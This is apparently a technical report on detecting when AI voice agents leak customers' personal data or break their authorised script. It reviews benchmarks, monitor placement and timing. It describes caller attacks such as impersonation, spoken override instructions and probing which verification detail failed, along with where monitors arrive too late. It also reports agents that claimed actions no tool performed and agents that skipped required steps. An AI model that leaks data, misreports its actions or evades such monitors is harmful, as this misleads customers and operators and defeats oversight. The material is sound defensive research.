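# Detecting when an AI voice agent discloses personal data or departs from its authorised script during a live call

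## How an AI voice agent handles a call, and what a monitor looks for

An AI voice agent holds spoken conversations over the telephone and can look up or change records through software tools while it talks. Banks use such agents to handle card requests and clinics use them for intake and reminders, as Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) note in *VAmoS Bench*, a benchmark of simulated calls to a fictional bank's card line. Access to records creates the risk that the agent will disclose personal data to someone who has no right to it, or depart from the statements, steps and topics that the company authorised.

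A monitor is a separate program that reads the call in progress and checks whether the agent has broken a rule. *Build a voice agent that won't go off script* (Campbell, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, explains that the monitor is kept separate so that a caller who derails the agent does not also disable the check. This protection is probably only partial when the monitor is also a language model, because it reads the same words from the caller.

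### One turn of a call

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. A cascade chains three models: speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a language model works out what to do and say, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with or without a transcript. The two designs overlap in practice, because products built on a single speech-to-speech model often use separate services to handle tools and timing.

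In a cascade, recognition runs while the caller is still talking, and the difficulty is telling when the caller has finished. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested agents that negotiate freight prices, using recorded lines in place of a human carrier. Their two cascades first waited for a short silence (0.2 seconds in one, 0.55 in the other), and then a second detector judged whether the turn was over. Because of the shorter wait, that cascade's detector declared an end in the middle of a line 513 times in 77 calls, although the software joined the pieces before the agent answered. A monitor on such a system may receive one spoken sentence as several fragments.

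Once the caller's turn is over, the recogniser finalises the transcript, the language model outputs a tool call if it needs one, and the company's software runs it. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes this as the conventional order. The model can answer with speech, a tool call or both, and it can chain calls. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside cascades, allows up to ten calls before the caller speaks again. The agent can therefore act on a customer's records several times during what the caller hears as a single pause. The synthesiser can start speaking as soon as the language model has written the first piece of its reply, so the caller may hear the opening words before the model has finished the sentence.

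The cascade is useful for monitoring mainly because it produces text between its stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends this design to developers who want to run policy checks on text and generate speech only from an approved answer.

A speech-to-speech turn follows the same outline but gives a monitor fewer places to look. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* guide describes the process for its Realtime interface. By default, the server detects when the caller starts and stops speaking. The model then responds automatically, sending small pieces of audio along with a running transcript of its own words. If the model needs a tool, it produces a function name and arguments. The deploying company's application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and asks the model to respond again.

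The caller's side of the transcript is less reliable. The speech model works directly from audio, so any transcript of the caller comes from a separate recognition model. OpenAI warns developers that this transcript may differ from the speech model's interpretation, and it can arrive after the reply has begun. A monitor that compares the caller's answers with a customer record may therefore be checking something different from what the speech model understood.

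Most speech agents still wait for silence before they answer, according to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), but some newer models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at once. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-Live, handles the conversation, passes tool use and business rules to a separate text model, and can keep talking while that model works. OpenAI tells developers that their own application still has to check permissions. In the freight tests, 121 GPT-Live replies depended on a tool's decision about a price or other compensation, and in 79 of them the agent started speaking before the decision arrived. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the 21,000-peso ceiling, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. The record of tool calls can therefore look clean even when the agent has said something it shouldn't have.

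Callers also talk over the agent. Sometimes they want to interrupt, and sometimes they only say "uh-huh" to show they are listening, which linguists call a backchannel. On default settings, both freight cascades stopped speaking at nearly every backchannel. In one call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent was starting to say that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something when the carrier said "ok", and the agent registered a deal at 16,500. The log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question asking for agreement, but the carrier had heard only the beginning.

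A monitor that relied on such a log would be wrong about what the caller heard. It might report an address that the agent never spoke, or credit the agent with a warning that the caller never heard. OpenAI's Realtime interface has a different problem, which is that it does not supply a shortened transcript of what the caller heard before interrupting. OpenAI says the server produces audio faster than real time, so part of a reply is often still unplayed when the caller interrupts. The software then removes the unplayed audio and its text from the conversation. To reconstruct what the caller heard, a monitor needs its own copy of the words and a record of how far playback got.

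### Disclosures, scripts and errors

Personal data is information about a person who is or could be identified, such as a name, an address, a balance, the last digits of a card, or the fact that the card is active. An agent can disclose it without saying a name or number. For example, if the agent answers "no, that isn't her address", the caller learns something about the customer.

An improper disclosure is personal data spoken to someone not entitled to it, or spoken before the conditions for saying it are met. The same words may therefore be allowed on one call and improper on another. Meyer and colleagues set such conditions for Riley, the agent at their fictional bank. The caller must give the last four digits of a card, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Riley may look up the account to compare the answers but must not read anything back until they match.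 If they do not match, Riley does not share or change anything and refers the caller to a published number.

The authorised script is everything that the operator requires, allows or forbids the agent to say and do, whether or not the wording is fixed. With a language model the wording usually varies, so the script is in practice a set of rules. They come in four kinds:

- Required statements. Riley has to give 14 business days as the delivery estimate for a new card. A violation here is an absence, and a monitor can call it only once the moment for the statement has passed.
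- Forbidden statements. Campbell's example agent, a hotel receptionist, must not reveal its internal instructions, even to a caller who claims to be running a security audit. The violation is in the words themselves.
- Order of steps. Riley must offer to freeze a lost or stolen card that is still active before replacing it. Each step may be fine alone, and the fault appears when the later one happens without the earlier one.
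- Permitted topics. The receptionist can handle room bookings, restaurant tables and a few similar requests, and offers to pass anything else to the front desk. A single stray sentence may be harmless small talk, so a monitor may have to read several before it can tell.

Some rules belong to more than one kind. For example, "Say nothing from the record until the caller passes verification" forbids certain statements and also sets an order. Most improper disclosures will also break the operator's script, but the two faults are still worth treating separately because they require different evidence. Whether a disclosure is improper depends on whose data it is and who is listening, while detecting a departure from the script requires comparing the call with what the operator wrote.

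To check rules about order and entitlement, the monitor must keep a record of what has happened so far in the call, such as whether the caller has passed verification. This record is called the session state.

Monitors make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the monitor flags something that is not a violation, such as the agent reading an address to a verified customer. A miss is a violation that the monitor does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of violations that it misses, so neither can be calculated from the other. Both rates also need a unit, such as per reply or per call. A call contains many replies, so a false-alarm rate of one per cent per reply produces many more false alarms than one per cent per call.

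### An invented call about a lost card

The following call is invented. Its rules are those of Riley's bank.

A woman calls to report a lost card. She gives its last four digits, 4417, the name Helen Marsh and the address 12 Alder Road. The agent looks up the card, which is active and registered to Helen Marsh at 48 Corbett Street. It tells the caller that the name matches but the address does not. She says she moved recently and asks which address the bank has. The agent reads out 48 Corbett Street. She says that was her old flat and asks for a new card. The agent orders a replacement and tells her it will arrive within 14 business days, but does not offer to freeze the lost card.

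| Fault | Kind of violation | What a monitor needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says which detail was wrong | Improper disclosure | The session state (verification has failed) and the rule against giving anything back after a mismatch |
| The agent reads out the address on file | Improper disclosure | The session state, and the lookup result, which shows that the address came from the customer's record |
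| The agent replaces the card without first offering a freeze | Departure from the script (order of steps) | The tool calls, the card's status and everything the agent has said since the caller reported the loss |

A program that searches the agent's speech for names, numbers and addresses would miss the first fault. The fault still helps someone testing stolen details, because it confirms the name and narrows the search to the address. Meyer and colleagues found this leak common in their simulated calls, even among agents that correctly refused to act for an unverified caller.

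A monitor can easily recognise a spoken address, but it is harder to tell whether the agent should have said it. If the agent had only repeated "12 Alder Road" to check that it had heard correctly, the sentence would have had the same form but disclosed nothing from the record. The disclosure also undermines verification. Once the caller agrees that Corbett Street was her old flat, the call contains the right name and address, and a monitor that looks only for matching details would mark her as verified. The session state therefore has to include who said the address first.

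In the last fault, everything the agent says is correct, including the "14 business days" that the script requires. A monitor can tell only from the tool record that the agent ordered a replacement, and only from the earlier conversation that it had not first offered a freeze. The order also breaks the bank's rule against changing an account before verification. This is why Meyer and colleagues grade speech and tool calls as one record. A transcript can contain "your card is frozen" when no tool froze it, and the database can end up correct even though the agent disclosed personal data during the call.

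All three faults are still faults even if the caller really is Helen Marsh and has just moved. The rules depend on what the caller has established during the call, and a monitor cannot find out anything more.

### How speech differs from chat

In a chat window, an operator can hold a message until a check is complete, and the customer sees only a slower reply. On the telephone, the caller hears the agent's words as it speaks them. Once the caller has heard "48 Corbett Street", cutting the agent off can only prevent further disclosures. The bank may still be able to cancel the replacement card order before it posts the card. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional reading of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. Software can stop at this boundary to check a tool call,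 and the nearest equivalent for speech is the moment before playback.

Holding the audio back creates a silence, and people notice silence quickly. Earlier research cited by Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the most common gap between speakers' turns was between 0 and 200 milliseconds across ten languages. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, recorded pairs of people in ten-minute conversations and measured an average gap of 248 milliseconds. Three raters who watched clips of gaps longer than two seconds found them more awkward between strangers than between friends, and the difference grew with the length of the gap. Those conversations were face to face, and someone who has just asked a bank to look something up will probably tolerate a longer wait. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for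 Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a preferred response time of around one second for conversational agents.

Voice agents already run slower than that. The median wait in the freight tests was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, excluding telephone network delay, and a tool call added about a second. A monitor that holds every reply for one more second lengthens this wait. If it lets the audio play while it checks, the caller may hear the address before the check finishes.

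## How often voice agents disclose protected data or skip required steps

Most measurements of these faults come from simulated calls. Researchers can count the faults in these calls because they wrote both the customer's record and the caller's story, so they know what the caller was entitled to hear. A real bank often cannot be sure of that, even after the call. But every rate measured this way depends on which situations the researchers chose to simulate.

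### Refusing to act and refusing to tell

The most direct evidence is the bank-card test by Meyer and colleagues, whose rules the Helen Marsh call followed. They tested eleven voice agents available in late July 2026 on 100 scenarios, three times each, for a total of 3,300 calls. In each call, a simulated caller with a private goal spoke to the agent over audio, and the agent worked on a fresh copy of the bank's database. The caller could repeat a refused request or demand escalation, and only the caller could decide that the call was over, so an agent could not pass by stalling. A language model then marked the combined record of speech and tool calls against criteria the researchers had fixed for that scenario. Most scenarios had one criterion and a few had two or three, and an agent had to meet all of them to pass.

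Agents passed 63.1 per cent of all calls, with the weakest agent at 43 per cent and the best at 71. They passed 73.4 per cent of the adversarial calls, in which the caller applied pressure, but only 52.2 per cent of the calls in which the caller needed several dependent steps or had more than one card. Pass rates on the adversarial calls differed sharply between scenarios. Each row below covers 33 calls, three by each agent.

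| What the caller does | Calls passed, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a branch manager, to get round verification | 33 |
| Applies pressure as a supposed bank employee | 32 |
| Speaks instructions meant to override the agent's own | 32 |
| Claims to have passed verification earlier | 29 |
| Probes which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Fails verification repeatedly | 11 |
| Probes for the name or address on file | 11 |
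| Impatiently tries to skip the offer of a freeze | 13 |
| Demands a replacement card without a freeze | 1 |

Agents passed 126 of 132 calls in the four scenarios where the caller tried to get round verification, but only 35 of 99 in the three that tested confidentiality. One plausible explanation is that turning away someone posing as a branch manager takes a single decision, whereas a caller who has failed verification keeps asking why, and the agent has to keep explaining its refusal without revealing anything. Language models learn to be helpful and to give reasons, but in these calls a helpful reason such as "the address doesn't match" discloses protected information.

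Most of the 64 failures in the confidentiality scenarios are probably disclosures, since Meyer and colleagues describe the same pattern in words, but the exact number is uncertain. Calls that produced no verdict also count as failures. There were 57 of these across the whole test, nearly all because the call never connected. They average about one for every two scenarios, so they account for few of the 64 failures unless they cluster in the three confidentiality scenarios. A call can also fail on another criterion if its scenario has more than one.

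It is also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. Six of the eleven agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model. These six account for 18 of the 33 calls in each row, and the paper gives single-scenario results only for all agents together, so the eleven passes on repeated failed verification could all belong to the other five agents.

### Skipped steps and false reports

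The lowest score in the table is for the caller who demands a replacement without a freeze, but how serious this is depends on how one reads the rule. Meyer and colleagues describe it in one place as freezing before replacing and in another as *offering* a freeze before replacing. This caller has arguably turned down the offer already, and some operators would not mind an agent that skipped it. Others would want the offer made regardless, because an unfrozen stolen card can still be used. The 13 of 33 for the impatient caller is better evidence of a real weakness, since that caller was trying to hurry past the offer. In both scenarios the agent could skip a step while the conversation remained fluent, so catching such omissions requires the separate methods described under departures from the script.

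Agents also reported things that had not happened. One told its caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new one, when the record held a single order and no cancellation. A review of the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, spread over ten of the eleven agents:

- In 14 cases no tool result supported the agent's claim.
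- In four the claim contradicted a result that a tool had returned.
- In nine the agent announced a state too early or described an existing one wrongly.

The true number is probably higher. The review covered only the judge's explanations for failing calls, so it would have missed any mismatch in a call that passed and any mismatch the judge did not mention. Only seven of the 27 came from a criterion that directly required a truthful account.

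Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only one banking task, uses synthetic callers, and has no human-labelled calls to check the judge against. They all work for Veris AI, which built and runs the simulation platform. The lack of human labels matters most for the confidentiality rows, because it is hard to decide whether "some of those details don't match" gives anything away, and a judge that was strict about it would lower those scores. But a slightly strict judge would not explain a gap as wide as 95 per cent against 35, so the contrast between refusing and keeping quiet is more reliable than either figure alone.

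### What the agent can read

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested how much the agent's access to records matters. They built three settings (a bank call centre, a company IT desk and a logistics dispatch line) and ran seven audio language models as the agent. An attacking program based on GPT-4o spoke to each agent for up to ten turns, adapted to the replies, and played one of five characters, such as an impatient customer or a supposed insider. A language model then judged from the transcript whether the attack had worked.

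The researchers ran the attacks against agents that could read raw customer records and against agents that could only query an intermediate layer and interpret the results. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the seven models.

| What the attacker wanted | Agent reads raw records | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| To get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
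| To obtain private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| To gain powers beyond the caller's own | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| To plant false data or instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| To draw the agent into unrelated tasks | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The way such a layer works explains the two zeros. An agent that reads the raw record has the correct security answer in its context while it checks the caller's answer, so a persuasive caller can get it to reveal the correct answer or approve a wrong one. In the bank prompt that Li and colleagues print, the agent instead passes the caller's answer to a function, which returns a session token only if the answer is correct. The agent can't fetch a balance or make a transfer without that token, even if a caller persuades it to try.

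For the same reason, the zeros are weak evidence that the models would withhold personal data. The judge counted a bypass only when the agent disclosed something or acted without a valid session, so a caller who got a valid session by guessing the security answer would not have counted. None of the listed bank functions returns an address, an email or a date of birth, so the agent had no such data to disclose. An agent at a real bank or clinic needs some of this data to serve verified customers, and once the data is in the conversation, the agent can disclose it to the wrong person.

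Still, the design point applies to the bank-card test. Riley looks up the customer's row and compares the details itself, so it can reveal which one was wrong. If a function had made the comparison and returned only "not verified", Riley could not have told Helen Marsh's caller that the name matched and the address did not. That change would remove much of the most common leak before a monitor had to catch it, but it would not help with the freeze step.

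Query-only access also did little to improve the models' behaviour. With this restriction, the five closed models from OpenAI and Google became somewhat more likely to accept planted data or instructions (GPT-4o went from 4.8 to 8.4 per cent), while the two open-weight Qwen models became less likely to do so. All seven models remained easy to draw into unrelated tasks such as arithmetic or general-knowledge questions. These tasks depart from the permitted topics and cost the operator money but do no obvious harm to a customer, so counting them with leaks of account data would give a misleading overall rate.

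These percentages are hard to generalise. The agents' prompts told them to follow policy strictly but also never to refuse to help, which probably made them more likely to comply with requests. In all but the identity-check attacks, the bank attacker started with valid credentials. The judge's rule defined a privacy leak as revealing personal data without asking whose it was, so telling a verified customer her own address could count as a leak. The number of attempts behind each rate is also unclear. The paper describes 50 attempts per model and attack type, which can produce only even whole-number percentages, but the published rates include 10.4 and 9.5. Li and colleagues also do not report the bank results separately from those for the other two settings, and all seven models date from 2024 or 2025.

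Three human participants tried the same attacks as the attacking program on agents that could read raw records. They got past the identity check more often than the program did with every model, at rates between 13.6 and 22.0 per cent. On the other attacks, they did better than the program against some models and worse against others. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but the result is a reason not to treat the automated figures as an upper limit.

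### Genuine callers who fail verification

A caller who fails verification may be a genuine customer whose speech the system misrecognised, rather than an attacker. The benchmarks suggest that this is common.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial speech-to-speech systems on spoken versions of 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the tasks in text. The voice systems completed 31 to 51 per cent with clean audio, and 26 to 38 per cent when the simulated callers had varied accents, spoke over background noise and interrupted. Much of the gap with GPT-5 seems to come from weaker reasoning, because GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason at length before it answers, completed 54 per cent, only three points more than the best voice system on clean audio.

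These rates measure task completion, not disclosure, so the 91 failed calls that two raters reviewed by hand are more useful here. Ray and colleagues report that authentication was the main bottleneck, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. The raters also found the same kind of false report as in the bank-card test, including an agent that said it had updated a shipping address without making any tool call. In the retail tasks, accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one, although the accents came from synthetic voices and results may differ with real speakers.

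*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested five speech-to-speech systems over telephone-quality audio with noise and dropped frames. The systems misheard about one spoken credential in six. The best, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, had an error rate of 10.4 per cent, and its smaller version had 20.2 per cent. If a caller has to give three details, as at Riley's bank, and each has an independent 10.4 per cent chance of being misheard, the agent would mishear at least one of them for about 28 per cent of genuine callers on the first try (1 − 0.896³). The real share who fail is lower, because many would get through when the agent asked again and mistakes on the same line are probably not independent, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

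Agents in the bank-card test passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller asked which of their details was wrong. The bank's rules forbid agents to answer, even when the caller is a genuine customer. Meyer and colleagues class this scenario as adversarial, but similar calls will also happen without an attacker, because a customer whose surname the agent has misheard will ask the same question.

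Bhosale and colleagues include a type of call in which the caller fails an identity check and the agent must not reveal even that a record exists. In their healthcare calls, a caller who passes every check may still have no right to a particular record. The overall scores combine the failed-check calls with eight other types, so they do not measure how often agents disclose data. Scores also vary with the subject of the call. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 20 per cent of the banking calls and 67 per cent of the travel calls, with the same test software and the same nine types of call. A result from one bank-card line is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform for a clinic or a debt collector.

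### Correct results reached the wrong way

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge of violations with human judgement, which none of the tests described so far did. It tested twelve voice systems on 213 scenarios in airline customer service, healthcare staff administration and IT support, five times each. Software compared the final database with the correct one. Separately, an LLM judge scored what the paper calls faithfulness, which is whether the agent stayed within its instructions, the company's policies, the tool results and what the caller had said.

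Human linguists scored a sample of the same conversations. On faithfulness, the judge's agreement with them was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two linguists agreed with each other at 0.74. The judge was therefore about as consistent as a person on this question, at least in these three settings. This suggests that a language model can do this sort of scoring, but it does not validate the judge in the bank-card test, which used different criteria.

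Completion and faithfulness turned out to be quite different things:

| System | Tasks completed | Mean faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 73.9% | 0.36 |
| Cascade built on Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 0.46 |
| Cascade built on GPT-5.4 | 60.9% | 0.75 |

The system that most often left the database in the correct state was among the less faithful. An operator choosing an agent by completed tasks would have picked it over a cascade that broke fewer rules. But faithfulness covers much more than disclosing protected data and skipping required steps. Misquoting a fee lowers the score just as skipping a required confirmation does, so the score doesn't show how often agents disclose protected data.

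Bogavelli and colleagues also found that speech-to-speech systems violated policy in more conversations than cascades did, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. They warn that the comparison may be unfair because cascades more often failed to finish the conversation, which left them fewer chances to violate policy. The test also included only three speech-to-speech systems, so the difference is a reason to watch such systems closely but only weak evidence that the architecture itself causes violations.

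To pass on accuracy, a call needed the right database state, an acceptable faithfulness score and correctly spoken details. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed at least once in five attempts on 71 per cent of scenarios, but the estimated chance of passing all five was 28 per cent. The scenario was the same each time, and most of the variation came from how the conversation went. An agent that handled a failed verification properly in a test call before launch may well mishandle the next one, which is a good reason to check live calls as well as test in advance.

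### From test calls to ordinary calls

Each test rate applies to a particular situation, so neither two-thirds nor 15 per cent can be taken as the share of all calls in which voice agents leak data. Calculating the rate for a working phone line requires multiplying the rate in each situation by the share of calls in which it arises, then adding the results.

Suppose a bank's agent discloses something improperly in 60 per cent of calls from people who fail verification and ask why, and in 0.1 per cent of all other calls. If 3 per cent of callers fail and ask why, the bank will have about 190 improper disclosures in 10,000 calls. If only 0.3 per cent do, the same agent will make about 28. Benchmarks can estimate how the agent behaves in each situation, but measuring how often the situation comes up requires the operator's own records. Benchmark designers have no reason to match that frequency.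 Meyer and colleagues applied adversarial pressure in 32 of their 100 scenarios because those scenarios are informative, and presumably far fewer than a third of a bank's callers are trying to cheat it.

A rate per attempt, however, understates the risk from a determined attacker. In the main tests by Li and colleagues, the most resistant model with raw record access let the attacker past the identity check in 9.2 per cent of attempts. If each call had the same independent chance of success, someone who called ten times would have a probability of about 62 per cent of succeeding at least once. A limit on failed attempts per account would cut this probability sharply, provided the count carries over from one call to the next.

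None of these studies counts disclosures by agents that serve real customers. Such a count would need call recordings and a way to establish afterwards who was calling. It would also have to exclude database breaches, such as the theft of stored recordings or customer records, because a monitor on the live call could not have prevented them. Spoken disclosures are harder to notice than breaches. The company finds out if someone reviews the recording or if the customer traces a later fraud back to the call, and the person who heard the data may have good reason not to report it. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agent protects personal data.

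## Where the monitor reads the call, and how much time it has

An operator can connect a monitor to a call at six points. The choice determines what evidence the monitor gets and whether that evidence arrives before the caller hears anything. The table shows the six points in the invented lost-card call.

| Reading point | What it shows in the Helen Marsh call |
|---|---|
| The caller's transcribed turn | The name, the card digits and "12 Alder Road", and later the question about which address the bank has |
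| The proposed tool call | The account lookup, and later the replacement order |
| The tool result | The active card and the address on file, 48 Corbett Street |
| The reply text before synthesis (cascades only) | Both disclosures, before any audio exists |
| The transcript from a speech-to-speech model | Both disclosures, when the audio may already be on its way |
| The outgoing audio | Both disclosures as the caller will hear them, and anything else the software plays |

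No single monitoring point covers all three faults in that call. *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, from the vendor Uniphore, describes a design with checkpoints at the caller's turn, the tool call and the reply. It gives delay figures for each but does not describe how Uniphore measured them.

### The caller's words

The caller's turn is the earliest evidence available. It can reveal an attempt to manipulate the agent, such as a spoken instruction to ignore its rules. It also shows which details the caller supplied, and these belong in the session state. It cannot show a disclosure, because the agent has not answered yet. Nor does the wording of a reasonable question like "Which address do you have for me?" distinguish a verified customer from an impostor, who would use the same words.

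LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a check that runs after the caller speaks and before the model replies. LiteLLM is software that sits between a company's application and the model provider. When a call connects, it switches off automatic replies in OpenAI's Realtime interface. After each caller turn, it waits for the transcript, checks it, and requests a reply only if it passes. If the check finds a blocked phrase, LiteLLM cancels any reply under way and makes the model speak a warning instead.

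If automatic replies are left on, the agent may start replying before the caller's transcript arrives. Switching them off prevents this, but every turn then has to wait for transcription and the check, including the great majority that are harmless.

The published example blocks the phrase "system update", which would also stop a customer who says their banking app broke after a system update. The spoken warning includes the phrase that triggered it, so an attacker learns what to avoid. According to LiteLLM, the model never processes a blocked instruction. But LiteLLM has already forwarded the audio to OpenAI by the time it blocks the instruction, and none of the steps it lists deletes that audio from the conversation, so the blocked words may still influence a later reply. Only LiteLLM's own content filter currently supports this mode, and if a developer selects a different one, the software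 logs an error and runs the calls unchecked.

Uniphore avoids most of the waiting by running the check while the language model works. The model can reason and draft a tool call, but the software does not execute the tool call or send the reply to the synthesiser until the check has passed. According to Uniphore, small classifiers of 67 to 307 million parameters take 40 to 50 milliseconds, while language models of 8 billion parameters or more take at least 600 milliseconds. A small classifier will therefore usually finish before the reply is ready, but a larger language model may not.

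Both designs work only if the software can hold back the reply. That is harder with GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, because the model itself controls when it speaks. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers to remove the commands they previously used to start each spoken turn.

### Tool calls and their results

A proposed tool call consists of a function name and arguments, so ordinary code can check much of it. Uniphore checks whether the tool exists, whether the parameter names are right, whether the procedure allows the tool at this stage of the conversation, and whether the values are correct. For the stage check, it stores the procedure as a graph of steps and looks up which steps must come first. Together, these checks take less than a millisecond if the value check covers only the format.

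Checking that an account number came from the caller or an earlier lookup is slower. It may require another language model, which adds hundreds of milliseconds, so Uniphore does it only for the most consequential values, such as account numbers, amounts of money and medical codes.

In the Helen Marsh call, the stage check would stop the replacement order because verification had failed. It would detect the missing freeze offer only if the software recorded the offer as a step, because the agent makes that offer in speech, without a tool call.

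A tool call is also relatively easy to delay while a monitor checks it. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* describes a setting that pauses a tool until the application approves or rejects the call. The guide presents this as a way to involve a human, but a program can also make the decision. The agent can fill the pause by saying that it is checking. A monitor that reads only tool calls will miss everything the agent says, including what it says during that pause.

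Protected data usually enters the conversation through a tool result. A monitor that reads the result can check the agent's speech for the exact values it contains, such as "48 Corbett Street". The application can also remove fields the agent doesn't need before it passes the result on, which takes almost no time for functions it runs itself. The query-only agents that Li and colleagues tested went further and never received the raw record. Uniphore has no checkpoint at the tool result, which looks like a gap.

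Telling the model to keep data in the background is less reliable than removing it. GPT-Live accepts facts it should not say straight away, but OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* warns that it may repeat them aloud. OpenAI also notes that GPT-Live can keep talking while a result is held back for review.

### The agent's words

In a cascade, the software can hold the whole reply as text until it passes a check, so the caller hears nothing unchecked. Uniphore estimates that this adds one to three seconds, which could roughly double the wait that Popoca Moran and colleagues measured in their freight tests.

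Releasing the reply one sentence at a time reduces the delay to the time needed to check the first sentence, because the software can check each later sentence while the previous one plays. However, the software must then judge an unfinished reply, which has its own difficulties.

With a speech-to-speech model, a monitor normally relies on the transcript that the model produces alongside its speech. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes how the company's JavaScript developer kit checks this transcript using what it calls guardrails. The developer writes a function that checks the agent's words for violations. The kit runs this function every 100 characters and again when the final transcript is available, and cuts off the reply if the function reports a violation.

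The OpenAI package's code confirms the 100-character default. Developers can choose another interval, or set the value to −1 to check only the complete transcript. With −1, a reply that the caller interrupts may go unchecked, because it keeps no final transcript. The Python version also checks the transcript as it accumulates. It supports only output checks for these agents, so developers who also want to check the caller's words have to build that separately.

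These checks run while the audio plays, so they add no delay, but they protect the caller's data only if they finish early enough. OpenAI says they often do, because speaking a sentence usually takes longer than generating its transcript.

### Whether the verdict arrives in time

This example uses assumed numbers to show how the timing works. The agent speaks at 15 characters a second, and the transcript arrives at 200 characters a second. A check takes 0.3 seconds, and playback starts 0.3 seconds after the transcript starts arriving. The reply is long, and a customer's address begins at character 40.

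The check starts at 0.5 seconds, when the transcript reaches character 100, and the verdict arrives at 0.8 seconds. The caller would hear the address at about 3 seconds (0.3 + 40/15), so the software has more than two seconds to stop it.

If the transcript arrives only as fast as the speech, it reaches character 100 after 6.7 seconds. The verdict arrives at about 7 seconds, four seconds after the caller heard the start of the address.

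The general condition is that the verdict must arrive, and the software must act on it, before the sensitive words are played. With constant rates, this means

*k*/*r* + *c* + *s* < *p* + *n*/*v*

where:

- *k* is the character at which the software starts the first check that includes enough of the sensitive words to recognise them
- *r* is the number of transcript characters that arrive per second
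- *c* is the time the check takes
- *s* is the time needed to stop the audio (zero in the examples)
- *p* is the time at which playback starts
- *n* is the character at which the sensitive words begin
- *v* is the number of characters spoken per second

The table applies this to the long reply and to a short one, "The address we have is 48 Corbett Street." The short reply has 41 characters, fewer than the 100 needed to trigger a check, so the kit checks it only when the transcript is complete.

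| Reply and settings | Verdict arrives | Address begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply, fast transcript, check every 100 characters | 0.8 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s to spare |
| Long reply, fast transcript, check every 500 characters | 2.8 s | 3.0 s | 0.2 s to spare |
| Long reply, transcript at speech speed, check every 100 characters | 7.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s late |
| Short reply, fast transcript | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.3 s to spare |
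| Short reply, transcript at speech speed | 3.0 s | 1.8 s | 1.2 s late |

How far the transcript runs ahead of the speech matters more here than how often the monitor checks. For the long reply with the default interval, the transcript has to arrive at more than about 37 characters a second, or two and a half times the speed of speech.

If the transcript arrives no faster than speech, more frequent checks alone can't stop the caller from hearing an address. "48 Corbett Street" takes about 1.1 seconds to say, and a check that starts as soon as the street name is complete takes another 0.3 seconds. Playback would therefore have to run at least 1.4 seconds behind the transcript for the check to finish before the caller hears "48". A check that could recognise the address from its first word or two would need a shorter delay, but it would have less evidence.

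The size of this lead varies between systems. OpenAI's Realtime server produces audio faster than real time, so it should resemble the fast case. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) also reports a large lead, in an AI sales host that ran unattended on the streaming site Twitch. The host generated text first and synthesised speech from it, and captions issued at the time of synthesis appeared more than ten seconds ahead of the voice. An operator can measure the lead on its own system by recording when each piece of transcript arrives and when the matching audio plays.

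A large lead also means that the offending audio may already be queued when the verdict arrives, and stopping the model does not empty the queue. A verdict at 0.8 seconds does not prevent the disclosure if the queued address still plays at 3 seconds. OpenAI tells developers that with a WebSocket, a common type of connection, they must stop local playback themselves. On a phone line, some of the audio may already have left the company's server for the telephone provider, and *s* must include the time needed to clear it.

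### When the transcript has little or no lead

A full-duplex model has to adjust its speech to the caller, so it probably cannot generate far ahead. GPT-Live is therefore probably closer to the slow case, although the lead may vary with the connection. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends that most applications check transcripts while the conversation continues.

The transcript is also harder to use because, according to OpenAI, GPT-Live sends it in fragments with approximate timings and no marker for the end of a turn. The fragments can arrive unevenly, so a gap might mean that the agent has stopped talking or only that the network is slow. A monitor that waits for a complete sentence therefore has to infer where each one ends.

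An application that must check speech before the caller hears it has to hold the audio. OpenAI's procedure is to:

1. Collect the outgoing audio, and divide it into segments with a speech detector that the developer supplies.
2. Wait for the transcript of each segment and check it.
3. Play the original audio if it passes, and discard it if it fails, if the check times out or if the transcript is missing.

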